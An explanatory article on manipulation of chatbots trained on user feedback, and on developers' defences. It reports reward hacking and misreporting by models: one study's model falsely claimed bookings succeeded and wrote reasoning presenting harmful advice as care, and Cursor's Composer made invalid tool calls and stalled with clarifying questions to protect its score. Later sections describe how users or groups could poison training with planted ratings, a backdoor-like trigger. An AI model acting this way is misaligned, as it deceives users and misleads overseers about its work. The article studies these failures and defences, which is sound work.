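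For the second remedy, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users may never notice this influence, although they would eventually discover that a flight they had paid for didn't exist.

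The filter's failure in therapy and politics is more surprising, because it removed most of the harmful conversations there. The model still learned to be harmful from the borderline conversations that remained. The likely reason is that users rated slightly worse advice slightly higher, and training extended that pattern to advice much worse than anything in the filtered data.

The researchers also found that the trained model, in the reasoning it wrote before answering, nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, but a developer who checked it for signs of bad intent would have found mostly stated concern for the user.

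The users were all simulated, and their ratings came from small language models. Williams and colleagues concede that some situations were artificial, such as the advice conversations, where people who took the risk always had a good time. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the 2% result requires only a few real users to resemble the gullible ones. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some manipulation, but it doesn't show how much. Ratings also dominated the training in the experiment, whereas OpenAI combined them with other signals, which may be why the GPT-4o update was milder.

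### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described how it trains Composer, the model in its coding assistant, on live use. Its account, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, is unusually open about what went wrong. (RL stands for reinforcement learning, which means training a model by trial and reward.)

Cursor relies on implicit feedback. It records what programmers do after Composer answers, such as keeping its code or sending a dissatisfied message, and turns this into rewards. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Cursor adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for obvious faults and releases it, all in about five hours. It works this quickly because feedback is most useful for training the version that produced the answers, and a company that trains more slowly ends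 up using feedback on an older model.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on its users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them itself. The first two measures are also close to what Cursor rewards in training, so they can't fully show whether the code got better. A programmer who trusts Composer too much will keep bad code too.

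Composer twice learned to protect its score without doing the task. In one case, this involved the tools it often has to call, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor used to discard any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

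In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification, which was harder to recognise as a problem because it looked polite. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code it edited, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 point, and a difficult task has a 40% chance of success. Attempting the edit is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while asking a question is worth 0. Sometimes a question is the right response, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Composer would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward.

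Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because real users want to get things done and won't put up with a model that cheats. Each hack effectively alerts developers to a problem they can fix. This is plausible for a coding assistant that stops writing code, but less convincing for flattery, since users who are successfully flattered are the least likely to complain.

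### How the two loops can join

Tay's users were trying to change the bot, while OpenAI's and Cursor's models changed in ways nobody wanted because they were trained on users' reactions. Deliberate manipulation and unintended changes can also strengthen each other, because a company sees only the rating and not the reason for it. If training teaches a model to please users who are easily pleased, it will also teach the model to please users who pretend to be easily pleased.

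Williams and colleagues took positive examples only from the top sixteenth of conversations, or 6.25%, which could give such people disproportionate influence. Suppose 2% of users rate reckless advice so highly that all their conversations end up in that group. They then supply 2 out of every 6.25 positive examples, or 32%, which is 16 times their share of users. The calculation is the same whether they are lonely people who enjoy the encouragement or pranksters who want to make the model reckless.

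A sycophantic model also makes the first step of gaming easier, because it gives the answer an attacker wants more often. The average push from each attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model gives that answer. If p is 20% for a sycophantic model and 1% for a neutral one, each attempt pushes the sycophantic model about 16 times as far on average. The hotel owner would spend less time asking for new answers, because a sycophantic chatbot would soon put her hotel first.

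But a model that adapts to each kind of user may also stop the hotel owner from influencing anyone else's answers. If the chatbot knows she owns the hotel, training may teach it to praise the hotel only to her. Travellers would get the same answers as before, though she might think her plan had worked. To change what they see, she would have to use accounts that look like theirs to rate answers.

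A group is better placed to change how the model treats people like its own members. Williams and colleagues point out that users could deliberately train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile, for instance through its memory feature. The favourite-colour test suggests that almost any shared trait would work. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot that they keep parrots, then upvote every answer that recommends a useless supplement for the birds. Other parrot owners might start getting the same recommendation, and ratings from people without parrots would hardly weaken the effect. The trait would act much like the secret trigger in a backdoor, except that innocent people would set it off without knowing.

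The two loops could also weaken a filter like the one Ju and colleagues built, which flags users who often disagree with what the rest of the data predicts. If most people upvote flattery, the filter will predict a thumbs-up for flattering answers, and a user who keeps marking them down will look like a troll. A company that removed that user's ratings would lose some of the feedback that could have corrected the model.

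Nobody seems to have tested these combinations. Williams and colleagues simulated users who were easy to please, but none who pretended to be easy to please in order to change the model. Adding such users to the experiment would show whether the model learned to serve them as readily as it served the gullible ones, and whether the effect spread to people who hadn't joined in.

Cursor may be the first place where the loops could join. Its training cycle is short, and Jackson and colleagues are exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations. In a model trained for one company, each programmer's habits would have more influence. If a team kept everything Composer wrote in order to look productive, the model would learn that poor code was good enough. Cursor would get few dissatisfied messages to warn it, because the team would have what it wanted and the model would be rewarded.

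## What developers can do, and what it costs

A company can't see why someone clicked the thumbs-up, so it has to detect gaming from evidence such as how many ratings an account sends or what a conversation looks like. Honest users sometimes behave the same way as manipulators, so most defences also lose some honest feedback. How much they lose depends on the stage at which the company applies them.

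### Limits per account

Before anyone reads a conversation, the company can limit how many ratings it counts from each account, as Bursztein recommends for spam reports. Suppose 50 travellers each rate two answers about hotels in a small town, and the owner of one hotel rates 200. She supplies 200 of the 300 ratings, or 67%. If the company counts at most ten ratings per account, her share falls to 10 out of 110, or 9%. But if she opens 19 more accounts and spreads her ratings evenly across all 20, every rating counts and her share returns to 67%.

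How well a cap works therefore depends on how much an account costs. If each extra account costs the hotel owner 50 cents, 19 of them cost $9.50. If the company counts ratings only from subscribers who pay $20 a month, those 19 accounts cost $380. That would deter most pranksters, though perhaps not a seller who expects thousands of dollars in extra profit. It would also exclude ratings from everyone on a free plan. Asking for a phone number is less of a burden on honest users, but some of them won't want to give one.

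A company that separates feedback from users' identities, as Anthropic does, could still apply a cap by replacing each name with a random code. But then anyone with access to the data could link all of one person's rated conversations.

A cap does nothing against collective action, because 20 fans who send ten ratings each look just like the hotel owner with her 20 accounts. It also wastes the work of honest people who rate a lot, since someone who carefully rates 100 answers loses 90 of those ratings. A separate cap for each subject would discard fewer ratings from people with broad interests and restrict the hotel owner just as tightly.

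### Filtering conversations

Next, the company chooses which conversations to train on. Some attacks are easy to recognise. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study asks the model to repeat one of two sentences at random, so a filter could discard any vote on an answer that the user already wrote in the prompt. This would also remove votes from people who paste a paragraph and ask for light corrections, since they get most of their own words back. The hotel owner could avoid the filter by asking an ordinary question and retrying until she likes the answer, as many honest users do.

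A developer could also ignore praise and learn only from complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives some reason to do this. It examined two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Praise was rare in both, and the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found that people tended to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused.

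If the company ignored praise, the hotel owner's thumbs-up would have no effect, but she could still complain about every answer that recommends a rival. The company would also lose information about which of the chatbot's behaviors to keep.

Other filters look for feedback that suits only one person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained on this complaint might start giving vegan recipes to everybody. The researchers had a language model decide whether each complaint should apply to all future users who ask the same question, and it kept only 47.9% of the complaints. A person who checked 165 of these decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

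This filter could easily make the wrong decision about hotels. If a wheelchair user complains that a recommended hotel has steps at the entrance, the complaint may look like a personal requirement, although it contains a fact that other travellers need. If the hotel owner complains that the answer left out the best hotel in town, her complaint seems relevant to everyone who asks, and the filter checks feedback only for relevance, not for truth.

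Even finding the feedback is difficult. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports that a small OpenAI model found only 36% of the feedback in conversations where researchers had labelled every message. About 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. A company that relied on such a model would miss most of its users' honest complaints before it began to look for dishonest ones.

### Weighting people by their record

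A company can give more weight to people whose earlier feedback proved reliable, instead of judging each conversation separately. In their troll study, Ju and colleagues found that checking users as a whole worked better than checking their labels one at a time. But the company has to measure reliability, and the easiest measure is how often a person agrees with everyone else.

That measure penalises people who sincerely disagree. Suppose 100 people rate answers about hotels. Ninety-five of them don't notice whether an answer mentions steps, and give it a thumbs-up. The other five use wheelchairs and give it a thumbs-down. The company weights each person by the share of earlier votes that matched the majority, which is 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second. The share of thumbs-downs falls from 5% to

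(5 × 0.5) / (95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.5) = 2.8%

If the company drops everyone with a weight below 0.6, the share falls to zero. The next model then learns even less about steps, and a wheelchair user who complains about it will look even more unusual.

If the company scored people only on questions with a checkable answer, as Hao and Duan propose, wheelchair users would keep their full weight. So would the hotel owner, if she is honest about everything except hotels. The company could score people separately on each subject, but few users rate enough answers about small-town hotels to build a record.

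Taking the median of people's preferences avoids scoring anyone, but it also gives a small minority little influence, however strongly its members feel.

### Paying people to judge the answers

Companies can also have paid reviewers judge the chatbot's answers instead of users. The news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about one such programme at OpenAI. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise a set of answers ChatGPT generated. They compare four answers and score each from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve), according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*. The Insider reports that Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who have left its training setting on, after removing account details such as email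 addresses.

Under this system, users write the prompts, but contractors judge the answers. The hotel owner can ask about hotels as often as she likes, but a contractor who has never heard of her town has no reason to prefer the answer that puts her hotel first. She might still influence the result through the prompt. If she writes that her hotel has just won an award and asks for the best places to stay, the contractor may favour an answer that mentions the award.

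Reviewers may not catch a false claim once a model has learned it. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy. The article infers that other teams probably grade it. The reviewers mainly judge whether an answer does what the user asked and has a suitable tone. They mark down flattery and claims to personal experience, such as "as a chef, I like to", so they are more useful against sycophancy than against the hotel owner. It isn't clear whether OpenAI uses their scores instead of users' ratings or alongside them.

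Reviewers can cheat too. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox reports that contractors on OpenAI projects have been fired for having a chatbot do their work. If nobody notices, the company gets a chatbot's judgement when it paid for a person's. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers.

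Dilution also limits the influence of a single reviewer, but less than it limits that of a single user. If 500 reviewers share the work equally, each supplies 0.2% of all the scores, a far larger share than one of ChatGPT's 900 million users would supply. But the company chooses its reviewers, can give the same prompt to several of them, and can stop paying anyone whose scores look odd. In its documents, OpenAI tells the people who check reviewers' work to look at the overall pattern rather than one clue, and not to reveal what made them suspicious.

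Paid review is also expensive. One reviewer told 404 Media that the job paid more than $50 an hour. If reviewing a conversation takes ten minutes, each review costs at least $8.30. Reviewing one conversation a week from one in every thousand ChatGPT users would cost about $7.5 million a week. Review can also expose users' personal information, because OpenAI's software sometimes fails to remove it. Some conversations that contractors read include requests to keep the contents secret.

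A reviewer also knows less than the user about how an answer turned out. A programmer finds out whether the code worked, and a traveller finds out whether the hotel exists. A reviewer who sees only the conversation may give a high score to a confident answer that failed.

### Bounding each contributor's influence

During training, a developer can limit how much any one record changes the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical version of this limit. Developers usually use it to prevent people from working out private details of the training data from the finished model, but it also limits how much someone can deliberately influence the model.

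The definition compares two training runs whose data differ by a single record. For any set of possible trained models S, it requires that

P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(result in S without it) + δ

The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value gives a stricter limit. If ε is 1, adding the record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance for exceptions, called δ. If ε is 15, the limit rises to more than 3 million times as likely, which guarantees very little.

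The standard training method enforces the limit in two steps:

1. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction. The developer picks a maximum length C and shortens any push that exceeds it. If C is 1, a push of length 20 shrinks to 1, while a push of 0.5 stays as it is.
2. The developer adds up the shortened pushes and mixes in random noise, so that nobody can easily tell whether any particular example was there.

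A false claim about an obscure hotel probably causes a large training update, because the model assigns the claim a low probability. Shrinking that update weakens the attack, but the same method also weakens true corrections about obscure subjects, because the model assigns them equally low probabilities.

The definition limits the effect of a single record, but the hotel owner has 200 ratings. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). At ε = 1, this factor is already about 22,000 for ten records, so it puts no meaningful limit on the effect of her 200. The company can fix this by treating everything from one account as a single record, but then she can open more accounts, just as she can to avoid a cap.

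*Crowding Out The Noise* studies what differential privacy does to groups. It considers a group that wants to move a model's weights to a particular target, and calculates how far from the target the model could still be after training. With high probability,

remaining distance ≤ (1 − ηB)^T · D + noise penalty

D is the distance at the start, T is the number of training steps and η is the size of each step. B increases with the group's size, and shortening the pushes reduces it. Suppose D is 1 and training takes 300 steps. If ηB is 0.01, the first term falls to about 0.05. For a group half as large, ηB is 0.005 and the term falls only to about 0.22. The noise penalty is added to this term and is also worse for small groups. These guarantees assume a group that can tailor its data perfectly at every step, which no real group of users could do.

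The paper also tests the idea on programs that classify résumés, handwritten digits, photographs and bank customers. The group planted a signal in its data, as in Hardt and colleagues' experiments. The researchers trained some models with ε between 1 and 15, and others with no privacy protection. In all four cases, the stricter the privacy, the larger the group had to be for near-perfect success.

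Stricter privacy also made the company's models less accurate. The paper concludes that a company can't use privacy to keep out a determined group without making its model uncompetitive. Earlier research it cites found that accuracy can fall more for minority groups, whose examples are rarer. None of these experiments involved preference tuning or a chatbot, so they show the direction of the effect better than its size.

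Differential privacy makes it harder for the hotel owner to influence the chatbot, but also for the wheelchair users who agree to report steps. The paper warns that companies could use privacy as an excuse to resist organised users, though it found no specific evidence that any had. Group members may want some privacy themselves, because without it someone might be able to identify who took part.

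### Tests before release

After training, the company can compare the new model with the old one and decide not to release it if something has gone wrong. This works best for broad changes, such as a model becoming rude, unsafe or bad at maths, because they show up on many different questions. The company still needs a test for the specific fault, and OpenAI had none for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

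A company's tests can miss a narrow planted claim because they may not include a relevant question. Suppose the hotel owner's votes affect the answers to one in every million questions. If the company tests the model on 10,000 questions drawn at random from real conversations, there is about a 1% chance that the sample includes an affected question. If it includes one, and the model recommends her hotel in a fifth of its answers to that question, asking it once will miss the recommendation 80% of the time. Even when the hotel appears, the tester has no reason to think that the recommendation is wrong.

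Companies often have another language model grade the answers, and these judges can miss a specific error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by taking strong answers to hard questions and having a model insert one mistake into each. In one example, the model removed a condition from a database command, so the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and a smaller one then each revised the answers, once with feedback about the mistake and once without.

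The researchers took the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the inserted mistake, and asked a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. It chose the corrected one 80.9% of the time when the smaller model had done the revising, but only 54.6% of the time when the larger one had. The mistakes that the larger model missed without feedback were probably harder to spot. A judge that misses these mistakes may also miss ones that users plant.

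A company could improve its chances of catching manipulation by basing test questions on its training data. To influence the answer, the hotel owner has to rate answers about hotels in her town, and 200 ratings on such a small subject should stand out. The company could list the subjects that received unusually many ratings, ask the old and new models about them, and have people review the answers that changed.

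If that produced 1,000 subjects and each took 15 minutes to check, the work would take 250 hours, or about $12,500 at $50 an hour. That is cheap for a large company that releases a model every few months, but the checking would be much harder to fit into Cursor's five-hour cycle. This method would also flag plenty of honest activity, such as a burst of ratings about a newly released phone, and might miss an attacker who needs only a few votes.

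Testing doesn't discard individual ratings, but the company may have to abandon a whole round of training, including anything useful in it, if it can't find the cause of a fault. Some experimental models also change their weights during a conversation, after any release test. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that these updates need their own safeguards.

### What a company loses without user feedback

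The surest way to stop users from gaming the training is to ignore their feedback altogether. Whether that is sensible depends on how much honest feedback improves a model, and researchers disagree about this.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found mixed results from training on users' complaints. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The researchers took 1,000 complaints from each of two collections of conversations, had a stronger model write new answers either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained models on those answers. Using the content of the complaints helped on MT-bench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complicated. The paper also reports that the simpler approach of rewarding what users praised and discouraging what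 they criticised can make a model worse.

When a reward model compared the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS, it chose the one based on the complaint only 19% of the time. This rose to 48% when the model was also given the complaint. One explanation is that complaints improve an answer only for the person who complained. Another is that the model couldn't detect what was wrong with the original answer without the complaint.

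Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Besides the answers with inserted mistakes, they used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The table shows how often the revised answer dealt with the problem.

| Source of the problem | Model that revised the answer | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistake | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted mistake | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
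| Real complaint | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. But when only the revision made with feedback addressed a real complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. If automatic judges make this mistake routinely, developers who rely on them will wrongly conclude that user feedback is worthless.

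The results for inserted mistakes are fairly convincing because the researchers knew the right answer. However, the model that inserted each mistake also wrote the feedback about it, so the feedback was clearer and better informed than most users' complaints. The results for real complaints are less convincing. They measure whether the revision did what the user asked, which favours a model that was given the request. When a person checked some of the automatic judge's decisions, agreement was low (0.24, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

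The study also looked at revising single answers, not training a model on the feedback. It shows that users can point out faults a model would otherwise miss, but a company still has to use that information to improve the model. Automatic filters may be a particular problem, because a model that can't detect a fault may also classify the user who reports it as unreliable.

### How feedback can make a model worse

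Even small errors in reading feedback can build up over many rounds. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied this with two very small models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights. Each model did 30 tasks a day for a simulated user, and each night Kongsilp trained it on the attempts that had apparently succeeded. The 127 runs covered between two weeks and a year of simulated time. Most used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to buy what the user asked for.

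The runs differed mainly in how the system decided which attempts had succeeded. When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp also built a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. An early version mistook polite messages for success. When a user thanked the model for trying and then said he would look on his own, it treated him as fully satisfied. The next version still made this kind of mistake, and three of five runs with it collapsed after the first night's training.

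A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if they hadn't. For two weeks, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes. They then slowly declined, and by day 60 they were no better than a model that judged itself. Their training examples were still nearly all correct, but there were too few of them. A company that filters very strictly to keep out manipulators might also end up with too few examples.

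Across 97 of the two-week runs, models with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to finish worse, with a correlation of −0.81. Polite users can therefore do the same kind of damage as people who deliberately praise bad answers. A manipulator could presumably do more damage by thanking the model for every failure, though Kongsilp didn't test this. The models were also tiny compared with those behind the big chatbots, and each learned from one simulated user, so no other users' conversations diluted that user's influence.

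Users can't report failures they don't know about. In a second set of tasks, simulated customers contacted a service agent but couldn't see whether it had made the changes they wanted. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the examples it learned from, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. Similarly, in the booking test by Williams and colleagues, users approved of bookings that the chatbot had never made.

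Learning directly from follow-up messages gives more encouraging results with ordinary users. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges without first sorting the good feedback from the bad, and it improved on every test they used, including general knowledge and hard maths and coding problems. Their method gives some protection against irrelevant messages. If a user asks for a poem and then changes the subject to football, the new message hardly changes how likely the words of the poem are, so the model learns little from it. The method doesn't protect in this way against a hostile complaint about the poem. The conversations came from a curated collection, and a company's raw logs are probably noisier.

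Developers could get more informative feedback by asking people after they have seen the result. A customer could say a week later whether the refund arrived, and a traveller could rate a recommended hotel after staying there. Fewer people would reply, and the company would have to keep track of who had booked what. But if it counted only ratings from confirmed guests, the hotel owner would have to pay for 200 rooms to cast her 200 votes, though she could avoid this by booking rooms at her own hotel.
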